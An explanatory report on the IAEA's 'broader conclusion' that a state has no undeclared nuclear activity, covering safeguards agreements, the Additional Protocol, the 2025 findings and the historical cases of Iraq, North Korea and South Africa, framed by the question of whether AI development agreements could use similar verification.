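# The IAEA's broader conclusion: certifying that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity, and whether AI agreements could use a similar finding

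## What does the broader conclusion say, and which states have it?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each year it publishes a finding for nearly every state in which it applies its inspections and other controls. For about half of those states, the finding covers only the material that the government has declared. For 75 states in 2025, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in the country had stayed in peaceful activities, including any that the government might have failed to report. Inspectors and diplomats call this finding the "broader conclusion". A state that has it can expect lighter inspection at its declared sites.

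Inspectors can count the fuel rods in a pond that the operator has declared, but they cannot visit a plant they do not suspect exists. An agreement to limit AI development would face a similar problem, because a party could comply at every declared data centre while training a prohibited model at an undeclared one.

### The treaty and the agreements under it

The legal starting point is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III it must also accept safeguards, the technical measures the IAEA uses to check that it keeps this promise. Regional treaties banning nuclear weapons from Latin America, Africa, the South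 Pacific, Southeast Asia and Central Asia impose the same duty.

A state fulfils that duty by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to a general IAEA brochure, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or anywhere else under its control. Nuclear material means uranium, plutonium and thorium, so a hospital's radioactive sources are not covered unless they contain one of the three. The state first reports all the nuclear material it holds, inspectors verify that inventory, and later reports and inspections keep it current. The IAEA compares the work to a bank audit. Inspectors check a facility's records against the state's reports and then confirm that the material is there.

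The auditors measure nuclear material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235. These are planning figures that allow for losses in processing, and a skilled designer might need less.

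An audit of this kind tests correctness, or whether what the state declared is true. Testing completeness, or whether the state left anything out, is much harder. The IAEA holds that a comprehensive safeguards agreement gives it the authority to verify both, but concedes in its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* that the agreement alone gives it few tools for verifying completeness. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement whose model text dates from 1997, gives it more tools by requiring the state to report more and allowing inspectors into more places.

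Some states have almost nothing to inspect. Many of these have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures as long as the state has little or no nuclear material. In mid-2025, 86 states had a protocol of the current type, according to the IAEA Director General's report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The number of states with a finding is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world's nuclear industry the finding covers.

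The IAEA's Secretariat, its staff under the Director General, makes the findings. Inspectors and analysts decide whether a state such as Japan or Mexico has earned the broader conclusion, and their superiors approve the decision. The Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, receives the findings but does not vote on whether a state has earned the conclusion. In the *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), the Secretariat invited the Board to "take note" of the report and to authorise publication of the Safeguards Statement, the yearly text that contains the conclusions. The Board does vote on accusations, as it did in June 2011 when it adopted a resolution on Syria's non-compliance.

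### Two sentences that differ by a word

The Secretariat publishes for some states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", and for others that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Each statement is based on a set of negative findings, which the IAEA lists on its page *Drawing safeguards conclusions*.

| Finding by the Secretariat | "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | "Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
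|---|---|---|
| No indication of diversion of declared material from peaceful activities | Required | Required |
| No indication of undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Required | Required |
| No indication of undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole | Required | Not made, because the evaluation is unfinished or the state has no Additional Protocol |

Three imaginary cases show how the rows differ. An operator who removes spent fuel from a storage pond and hides it has diverted declared material. One who puts unreported uranium into a declared reactor to breed plutonium has used a declared site for undeclared production. A government that secretly builds an enrichment plant in a mountain falls under the third row, and only the broader conclusion covers that case.

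A state can receive the broader conclusion only if it has an Additional Protocol in force. The Secretariat must also have done enough verification during the year, evaluated all the relevant information it has about the state, and addressed every anomaly or inconsistency it found. It then judges whether anything that remains amounts to a safeguards concern. The Secretariat renews this judgement each year. Japan has had the broader conclusion every year since 2004, according to *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2026).

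The narrower conclusion is harder to interpret than the broader one, because states in very different positions receive it. Some have a Protocol in force and are waiting for the Secretariat to finish its evaluation. In 2023 these included Mexico, Thailand, Kenya and Iraq, and the wording implied no suspicion of any of them. Others have declined the Protocol, so the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material or activities, however well they behave.

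The narrower conclusion also does not clear a state of hiding nuclear activities. In 2023 the IAEA gave it to all 45 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no Protocol in force. Iran was one of them, although the IAEA stood by its assessment that undeclared nuclear-related work had taken place at a location there, and other safeguards questions remained open. Syria was another, although the IAEA considered it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in 2007 had been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The IAEA described both cases in the background text that accompanies the Statement, but not in the conclusion itself.

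### The findings for 2025

The table uses figures from an account of the Safeguards Statement for 2025 in the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June, gives the same numbers for the first two rows.

| States | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
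| Comprehensive safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement, no Additional Protocol in force | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Iran | 1 | Split: the narrower conclusion for sites that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect, none for material the IAEA could not verify at certain sites that they did |
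| Comprehensive safeguards agreement with an old small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Total | 190 | |

Iran's separate row comes from subtraction. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, 138 had a Protocol in force and 44 did not. Of those 44, 32 had the narrower conclusion and 11 had no conclusion, which leaves one state. That state must be Iran, which applied the Protocol provisionally until 2021. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) points out that Iran therefore does not count among the states with a Protocol in force.

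The previous year's figures fit this reading. A table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows that 31 states without a Protocol had the narrower conclusion for 2024. Grenada and Zambia then became eligible by updating their small quantities protocols, bringing the total to 33, or 32 without Iran. Sada El-Balad also reports that the IAEA reached conclusions for 179 states, which is 190 minus the 11 with old protocols. So the IAEA evidently counted Iran as a state with a conclusion, if only a partial one.

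Iran lacks even the narrower conclusion for some of its declared material, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have been unable to verify this material since Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in a letter of 29 January that, without reports on the damaged facilities and access to check them, it could not conclude that no diversion had occurred. Iran replied four days later that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

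In 2023, 74 states had the broader conclusion. They included states with large nuclear industries, such as Japan, Canada, South Korea and Sweden, as well as Germany, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and very small states such as the Holy See, Monaco, Andorra and Palau. Morocco received the conclusion for the first time in 2024, according to the IAEA's summary of that year's Statement. This brought the total to 75, where it stayed in 2025. A footnote in the 2023 Statement adds Taiwan, which the IAEA does not count as a state.

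Other footnotes limit the finding to the territory that particular agreements cover. The conclusion for the Netherlands excludes Aruba and the other Caribbean parts of the kingdom, where no Additional Protocol was in force. The conclusion for New Zealand excludes the Cook Islands and Niue.

Ukraine is among the 63 states still under evaluation. According to the EU statement, this is because conditions outside Ukraine's control keep the IAEA from verifying some of the material Ukraine declared. The statement also says the IAEA found nothing to raise a proliferation concern. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had no Protocol in force at the end of 2023, so they could not have received the broader conclusion regardless of their declarations.

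### Why eleven states have no conclusion at all

Until recently, the 11 states with old small quantities protocols would have received the narrower conclusion. They lost it because the IAEA changed its practice, and nothing in the published account suggests that any of them did anything new.

The problem began with the protocol's original 1974 text. It suspended most of the procedures in the comprehensive safeguards agreement, including two basic ones, to spare states with little or no nuclear material a lot of pointless paperwork. A state did not have to send an initial report of its nuclear material, and the IAEA could not exercise its right to carry out verification there. The Secretariat still reported each year that it had found no indication of diversion in these states.

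In 2005 the Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. The new version restored the requirement for an initial report and the right to inspect, and it closed the arrangement to any state that had a nuclear facility or planned one. But each state had to agree to the new text in an exchange of letters with the IAEA, and many were slow to reply. In 2020 Director General Rafael Grossi was still asking 31 states to amend or cancel their old protocols.

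The Secretariat announced the change in a footnote to the Statement for 2023. It wrote that the old text of the small quantities protocol "significantly affected" its ability to reach a credible conclusion, and that after so many years it could no longer draw one for states with that text. For 2023 itself, all 189 states under safeguards still received a conclusion, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. For 2024, 175 out of 190 did, and the other 15 were exactly the states with the old text. Kyrgyzstan was one of them, even though it had an Additional Protocol in force. Kyrgyzstan, Grenada, Zambia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines amended their small quantities protocols in 2025, leaving 11 states with the old text.

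Little nuclear material can be at stake in these countries, so the episode matters more for what it shows about the published sentence. For years the IAEA reported "no indication" of diversion in places where it had no right to look for one, using the same wording as for states where inspectors had spent weeks at the facilities. By declining to repeat it for them, the Secretariat made the remaining conclusions somewhat more informative.

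### The states outside the two main conclusions

The IAEA draws both main conclusions only for states that must place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Eight of the 190 states have no such duty, so the IAEA words its conclusions about them differently.

The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements. Each state gives the IAEA a list of facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA selects some of them for safeguards. JAEA's table lists ten selected facilities across the five states for 2024. The IAEA's published conclusion is that the material in those facilities either remained in peaceful activities or was withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow. The IAEA therefore looks only for undeclared withdrawals. All five states also have Additional Protocols, but a state without a comprehensive safeguards agreement may choose which of the Protocol's measures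 to accept. A finding that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use would in any case be false, because all five openly keep nuclear weapons.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their item-specific safeguards agreements cover only the material, facilities and equipment named in them, which each state undertakes not to use for any military purpose. For these three states, the IAEA concludes that the items to which it applied safeguards remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion does not cover anything else the state may have. India also has an Additional Protocol in force, but this does not change the kind of conclusion it receives.

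The total of 190 leaves out a few states. Three parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force by the end of 2025, so the IAEA could draw no conclusion for them. According to the EU statement, Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. The total also leaves out North Korea, which has an agreement in force, but the IAEA carries out no safeguards under it. The Director General's report of August 2025 includes North Korea and therefore lists 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, one more than the Statement.

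## Why did the IAEA start looking for undeclared nuclear activity?

For two decades after the first comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA drew no conclusions about undeclared material. Inspectors checked what a state had declared, one facility at a time. In 1991 they uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been checking declared material for years. The IAEA then spent most of the following decade changing its methods.

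### How inspectors worked before 1991

The technical objective of inspections under comprehensive safeguards agreements is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in good time and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection. The IAEA expressed this objective as four numbers. The significant quantity was the smallest loss that inspectors had to be able to detect. The detection time was the longest that a diversion should go undetected. The detection probability was the chance that inspectors would detect a loss of that size, and the false alarm probability was the chance that they would report one when nothing was missing.

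Suppose a thief needs the contents of five of a store's 100 sealed containers to obtain a significant quantity, and he replaces those five with dummies. If inspectors can always recognise a dummy, they will find at least one about 91 per cent of the time by opening 37 containers at random, but only about 42 per cent of the time by opening ten. False alarms arise mainly in plants that handle powders and liquids, where no measurement is exact and the records never exactly match the stock. Inspectors there must decide how big a gap counts as a loss. With a stricter threshold, they detect smaller thefts but wrongly accuse more honest operators.

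All four numbers apply only to declared material, so opening more containers in the store would not reveal any that the government kept elsewhere.

In 1990 the Secretariat wrote detailed criteria for how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility, which took effect in January 1991. The criteria were based on the assumption that a state might already have everything it needed to make a bomb except the nuclear material. That assumption justified guarding declared plutonium closely, but inspectors did not look for the secret plants it implied. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) acknowledges that the criteria hardly considered the state as a whole.

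The IAEA concentrated on declared material out of habit and practicality, not because the law required it. The agreements give the IAEA a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. When governments negotiated the model text, one proposed limiting inspections to the material that a state reported, and the others rejected the idea. The text also allows special inspections in places that routine inspections do not reach when the information from a state is inadequate.

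### What Iraq concealed

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Elsewhere in the same complex, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium and had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq was building an undeclared plant to enrich uranium with large electromagnets.

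Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement provides. On 18 July 1991, the IAEA's Board of Governors condemned Iraq for failing to declare nuclear material and activities. Governments wanted to know why the IAEA had missed the undeclared material and activities, though they did not complain about how it had checked Iraq's declared fuel.

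Inspectors did not know where to look for undeclared nuclear activity. Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly. He wanted the IAEA to use information from outside official channels, including the press and national intelligence services. Some governments distrusted such information, and Blix accepted that someone might supply it for ulterior motives, but he thought the IAEA should examine it critically rather than refuse it.

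In February 1992 the Board affirmed, in a chairman's summary, that existing agreements already gave the IAEA the right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities was under safeguards. A few states have since argued that a summary is not a formal decision, and that the authority to check completeness comes only from the Additional Protocol. Neither argument is convincing, because the Board has used chairman's summaries for matters as serious as Romania's non-compliance, and it issued this one more than five years before it approved the model Protocol.

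In its Safeguards Statement for 1991, published in June 1992, the IAEA admitted that, because its information and methods were limited, a state could break its agreement "without detection by the Agency", above all at sites the state had not declared. It also reported no sign that anyone had diverted a significant quantity of the material under safeguards. Both could be true because the old finding covered only material under safeguards and did not rule out undeclared activity.

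### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992. In its initial declaration, the government reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear site to check this account.

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in separated plutonium shows how long ago it was separated, because plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241 and chemical separation removes any americium that has already built up. The samples from Yongbyon suggested several separations over a number of years, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared.

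The IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that it had identified with the help of a member state's satellite images. It wanted to sample the waste there to help show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. In February 1993 the Board called this access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused, and on 1 April the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that no diversion had taken place. The Board reported the case to the Security Council.

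Laboratory analysis had shown that a declaration was false but had not located any hidden plutonium. Without access, inspectors could not establish the true amount. Seven years later, the IAEA (2000) reported that it still could not verify the initial declaration.

### South Africa: checking a history instead of a stockpile

South Africa cooperated with the IAEA. Its safeguards agreement entered into force on 16 September 1991, and the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly assembly of its member states, asked the Director General to verify that the country's inventory was complete. South Africa had produced highly enriched uranium outside safeguards for years, and there had been persistent claims that it had a weapons programme.

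A team of senior safeguards staff set out to reconstruct what the enrichment plants had produced. The method, which the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes, started from a balance of uranium-235. An enrichment plant does not create or destroy this isotope. It only concentrates it in one stream and removes it from another, so over the life of the plant:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

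If the feed contains more than the other terms can account for, the operator may have made product that it did not declare.

The uranium accounts did not balance at either of South Africa's two enrichment plants. The team thought poor bookkeeping might explain this. At the Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium, managers had measured the product properly but had no formal system for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless.

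An imaginary enrichment plant shows why such a gap matters. If the plant enriches natural uranium to 90 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the depleted stream, it produces about 217 tonnes of depleted uranium for each tonne of enriched uranium. If its operators misjudge the uranium-235 content of that stream by 0.01 percentage points, their accounts will be wrong by about 22 kilograms of uranium-235, which is almost a significant quantity.

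The team therefore needed evidence that did not depend on the balance. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors compared the plant's declared output with its operating logs, transfers between facilities and electricity consumption, for which figures existed from 1980. They checked some records at random and looked more closely at periods when production had fluctuated. They also measured samples of the uranium. The records agreed with one another and with the declared production.

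To check that the list of installations was complete, the team visited declared sites and others it chose itself. One was Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, where inspectors found a corrugated metal building that the air force said it used as a store and workshop. They took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa gave them access to every place they asked to see but would not name the suppliers of some imported uranium, so the inspectors could not examine the shipping documents.

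In September 1992 the team reported that it had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the country had completed six devices and left a seventh unfinished. It had also dug two shafts for underground nuclear tests at Vastrap in the 1970s and abandoned them.

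The 1992 finding was apparently still correct. South Africa had melted down the weapons' uranium and returned it to its Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The inventory that inspectors checked included this uranium but did not show that it had once been in bombs. The IAEA had verified that the inventory was complete without learning of the weapons programme.

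After the announcement, the team returned at the government's invitation, with nuclear weapons experts. It examined many thousands of operating records to check whether the pilot plant could have made more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. The answer depended partly on technical peculiarities, such as chemical losses caused by the plant's unusual process gas. Explanations of this kind also considerably narrowed the gap in the uranium-235 balance. The team judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the plant could have produced. It also traced the enriched uranium that the Atomic Energy Corporation had sent to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons, and concluded that all of it had been returned.

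Some gaps in the evidence could not be filled. Officials had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before de Klerk's speech. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, or how workers dismantled the first device. The discrepancy at the second enrichment plant, which made low enriched uranium, was still unresolved in September 1993. Most of the historical evidence also came from the government under investigation. The finding was strong because it would have been hard to forge fifteen years of records that agreed with one another and with the measurements.

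South Africa was an easy case in one respect, because it had already given up its weapons and wanted inspectors to believe it. Its Additional Protocol had been in place since 2002. Even so, the country did not receive the broader conclusion until about 2010, according to *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a Belfer Center study by Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards.

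### From Programme 93+2 to the first broader conclusions

These investigations relied on conditions that the IAEA could not expect elsewhere. Inspectors in Iraq had powers from the Security Council, and South Africa had invited inspectors to go almost anywhere. In December 1993 the Secretariat began Programme 93+2, a plan to make the search for undeclared activity part of ordinary safeguards. The name referred to its starting year and its planned length of two years.

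The Secretariat presented its proposals to the Board in February 1995, in two parts. The first part consisted of measures that existing agreements allowed, such as collecting environmental samples and using satellite imagery. *The Process of Drawing Safeguards Conclusions* (Stevens, 2011) explains that sampling was promising because even a well-sealed nuclear process releases small traces of material. Analysts would also evaluate everything the IAEA knew about a state together, instead of assessing each facility separately as they had before. The second part, which became the Additional Protocol, required new legal authority.

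In March 1995 the Board endorsed the programme's general direction. It repeated that safeguards should verify that a state's declarations were both correct and complete, to give "credible assurance" that the state had no undeclared nuclear activities. In June it took note of the Secretariat's plan to carry out the first part of the programme.

The second part took two more years. The Secretariat consulted governments on a draft until June 1996, when the Board set up a committee to negotiate it. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. North Korea's refusal was one reason to seek another agreement with states that already had a duty to declare everything. The Protocol would make wider access routine. Under the old agreements, the main way to reach an undeclared site was to request a special inspection, which implied suspicion and could lead to a confrontation.

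Few states brought the Protocol into force quickly. Australia's entered into force in December 1997, according to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), and only eight were in force by the end of 1999. The IAEA had finished evaluating all the information it had on two of those eight states. In its Safeguards Implementation Report for 1999, issued in May 2000, it announced that it had found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in either. The IAEA first used the term "broader conclusion" in that report.

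Australia was one of the two, according to ASNO's *The Year in Review*. Inspectors had used the Protocol there in 1999 to visit the Ranger uranium mine. The IAEA did not name either state in its public announcement, but the other was probably the Holy See, Jordan, Monaco, New Zealand or Uzbekistan. All five had a Protocol in force at the end of 1999, and ASNO's *The IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2000* lists them among the states with the conclusion for 2000. Japan also had a Protocol in force by the end of 1999, but it did not receive the conclusion until 2004 because the IAEA had a far larger nuclear industry to evaluate there.

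## What does the Additional Protocol let inspectors see?

The Additional Protocol extends a state's reporting beyond nuclear material to the rest of its nuclear industry, including laboratories and factories that have never held uranium or plutonium. Inspectors can also visit places that routine inspections do not cover, under a procedure called complementary access. The standard text is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, which diplomats usually call INFCIRC/540, after its document number. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that wants a Protocol must accept every provision of the model.

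### What a state must declare

Article 2 lists the declarations. Most are due within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, and the state must update them by 15 May each year. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains what analysts hope to learn from most of them.

The state must describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the processes from mining to waste storage) and say where it takes place, even if the research uses no nuclear material. Engineers can test a centrifuge for years without uranium, so an audit of nuclear material would miss their work. Analysts would want to know why a country with no plans to enrich uranium had a laboratory working on centrifuges. The state must report all such research that it funds, authorises or controls, including projects in other countries. For private research,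 it need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) and the treatment of certain wastes.

The state must supply a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, whoever owns the building. A workshop beside a reactor shares the site's power supply, security and trained staff, so a government could convert it to nuclear work more easily than it could convert a warehouse elsewhere. The state does not have to report a building's past uses, but the IAEA suggests doing so because inspectors may find old traces of uranium there and ask about them.

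States must also declare the manufacturing activities listed in an annex to the Protocol, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes and building hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive material. The state reports the location and scale of each activity, and analysts compare the output with the country's needs and exports. If a factory made 5,000 rotor tubes in a year, the country's declared enrichment plant installed 3,000 and customers abroad bought 1,000, the state would have to account for the other 1,000. They might be spares or rejects, or they might be in an undeclared plant.

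Every quarter, states report to the IAEA their exports of equipment on a second list and where the buyer intends to use each item. These reports can expose a programme in the importing state, because the IAEA can ask that state to confirm a purchase and expect an answer within 60 days. The export rules do not bind states that have no Protocol in force. In mid-2025, these included 47 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's August 2025 report to its General Conference. Some of them report exports voluntarily.

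The state must declare the location, status and capacity of its uranium mines and the plants that concentrate their ore, along with total national production. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium in a year, uses 180 and exports 100. The remaining 20 tonnes would be enough, after enrichment, for about three significant quantities. The most likely explanation is a stockpile. Analysts can check for one because the state must also declare each place that holds more than ten tonnes of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. The figures may not match exactly, since the Protocol does not require detailed accounts of uranium at this stage of processing.

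The state must also submit its approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years. A reprocessing laboratory makes much more sense in a country that intends to recycle its spent fuel than in one that intends to bury it. But a government will not list a secret project in these plans.

The IAEA stops applying safeguards to some waste that still contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The state must give 180 days' notice before processing this waste further, since that might recover the material.

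A government could leave a secret weapons programme out of all these declarations, but it would then break its obligations much earlier than it would without the Protocol. Failing to report a workshop that makes centrifuge parts violates the Protocol, whereas a state without the Protocol would not have to report the workshop until the work involved nuclear material or a nuclear facility.

### Where inspectors may go, and for what reason

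The kind of place determines what reason inspectors need for a visit and what they may do there. The table follows Articles 4 to 6 of the Protocol. The row on decommissioned facilities draws on the version that 13 European Union states signed, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998).

| Place | Permitted reason for a visit | What inspectors may do |
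|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | To assure the absence of undeclared material and activities; no prior question needed | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Mines, concentration plants, and declared places with impure or exempted material or certain wastes | The same | Look around, count and sample nuclear material, measure radiation, check records of it, take environmental samples |
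| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that they remain decommissioned | The same as on a nuclear site |
| Declared research laboratories, equipment factories and import locations outside nuclear sites | To resolve a question or an inconsistency about the state's declarations | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, check production and shipping records |
| Any other place that the IAEA names | The same | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples leave the question open |

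Inspectors have the most freedom on nuclear sites, where they can pick a building at random. To visit a factory that makes centrifuge parts, they must first have a question to resolve about the state's declaration. If the state cannot provide access to the factory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. For a location in the last row of the table, it may also offer access to an adjacent location instead. The Protocol does not allow these alternatives for nuclear sites or mines.

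The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit. When inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or to check a facility's design, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours gives an operator little time to move heavy equipment out of a building. The notice must be in writing and state the reasons for the visit and what the inspectors intend to do. Visits take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may accompany the inspectors, provided they do not slow them down.

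A state could get around these deadlines by delaying inspectors' visas, so the Protocol requires it to issue them multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request.

Article 4 also forbids the IAEA from checking the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors cannot work through a list of every declared laboratory and factory each year, as they might with the fuel in a reactor. This spares governments a second inspection system, but it leaves many declarations without an on-site check in any given year. On nuclear sites, the IAEA can partly make up for this by varying unpredictably which buildings inspectors ask to see.

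Visits of all kinds are fairly scarce anyway, with more than 1,300 facilities and other locations for the IAEA to cover. According to the agency's general brochure, an inspectorate of just over 275 people carries out more than 3,000 inspections, design checks and complementary accesses a year and spends over 14,000 days in the field, an average of fewer than five days per visit. These figures combine complementary access with routine work at declared facilities.

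### Can inspectors go anywhere at any time?

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit any declared location related to the fuel cycle and collect environmental samples at any location, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Popular summaries tend to overstate this access. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes access to "any facility, declared or not, on short notice" to investigate suspicious activity.

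The IAEA can request access to any location in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the Model Protocol does not exempt military bases. But at a base that the state has not declared, inspectors need a question that the visit would help to resolve, and they must take samples before they tour the buildings or go through the files.

Inspectors make some visits with no warning, but only as routine inspections under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, at agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA can therefore arrive unannounced only where it already knows there is nuclear material. Before it requests access to resolve a question, it must usually give the state a chance to explain. It can request access first if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance.

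### Protecting secrets during a visit

A state can ask for managed access, an arrangement that limits what inspectors see or learn. Article 7 allows this to prevent the spread of information that would help others make weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. In the IAEA's example, inspectors follow a set route that avoids a building's dangerous areas but still lets them understand what the building is for. An enrichment company might cover the control panels of its centrifuges and leave the pipework in view.

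The arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing what they need to do to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The state and the IAEA may well disagree about how much inspectors need to see in a particular room. If the covers hide too much, the IAEA can treat its question as unresolved, so a state with nothing to hide has a reason to be accommodating.

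The United States negotiated more protection for itself. According to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), the American version excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets the country decide when and where managed access applies. Such terms would make little sense in a state without nuclear weapons, since the government could use them to keep inspectors out of the places they most need to see. The American Protocol has a different purpose, which is partly to help the IAEA develop techniques for use elsewhere.

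### What a swipe can show

Environmental sampling usually means wiping surfaces with a cloth to collect dust. Laboratories then look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium and measure their isotopes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a particle containing 60 per cent must have been enriched somewhere. The Protocol lets inspectors take such samples in many more places.

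Inspectors can't tell from a particle alone how it reached the surface. It might have come from secret enrichment in the building, or from a second-hand pump or a visiting scientist's shoes. The IAEA reports that several laboratories are working on ways to measure the age of uranium particles, which would help to separate recent work from old contamination. The IAEA can send samples to its own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria or to others in its network of 26 qualified laboratories, which includes some in the United States, Russia, China and Brazil. It tests the laboratories' accuracy by having them measure comparable samples. This makes it harder for an accused state to dismiss a result as the work of one hostile government.

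Sampling at a chosen place requires the IAEA to know where to look. Wide-area sampling would instead collect air, water or soil samples at many points in a region to look for traces of a hidden plant. Article 9 provides for this, but the IAEA may not request access for it until the Board has approved the technique and its procedures and the IAEA has consulted the state. A state that cannot open a location for such sampling must try to offer an alternative.

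### Information that does not come from inspectors

IAEA analysts need a reason to look at one building rather than another. They get most of their information from the state itself, and the rest from the agency's own verification work and outside sources.

Commercial satellite images are among the most useful of these. Analysts use them to check what states have declared and to plan visits. The IAEA also buys images from radar satellites, which work through cloud and at night, and from satellites that pass over the same place often enough to show construction in progress. Images don't show what is under a roof, so they help analysts raise questions more than answer them.

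Scientific papers, government reports and company publications can reveal research that a state left out of its declaration. For example, a university group that publishes on the chemistry of reprocessing may work in a laboratory that its government did not declare. Trade data can show purchases of specialised equipment. The volume of this material is hard to manage, and the IAEA has begun to use machine learning to help collect and process it.

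Other governments also pass on information, sometimes from their intelligence services. The IAEA says that third-party material is "a very small part" of what it has, and that it validates this material and compares it with other evidence. Even so, a single tip about a hidden site could matter more than many routine reports. The IAEA may be unable to show the accused state where such a tip came from.

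### An unreported building near a reactor

Suppose a satellite image from March 2026 shows a new building near a research reactor. The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force, but its latest site map does not show the building. The worst explanation would be a hidden laboratory for separating plutonium from uranium irradiated in the reactor.

Analysts would first compare the image with older ones to find out when construction began. They would look for clues such as heavy ventilation or new power lines, and search for tenders, publications and equipment purchases connected with the site.

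The state might not have broken any rule, because its annual update covers the previous calendar year. A building put up on the site in February 2026 need not appear on the map until 15 May 2027. If the building were a new nuclear facility, however, the state would have had to report it earlier, because the standard arrangements require preliminary design information as soon as the state decides to build one.

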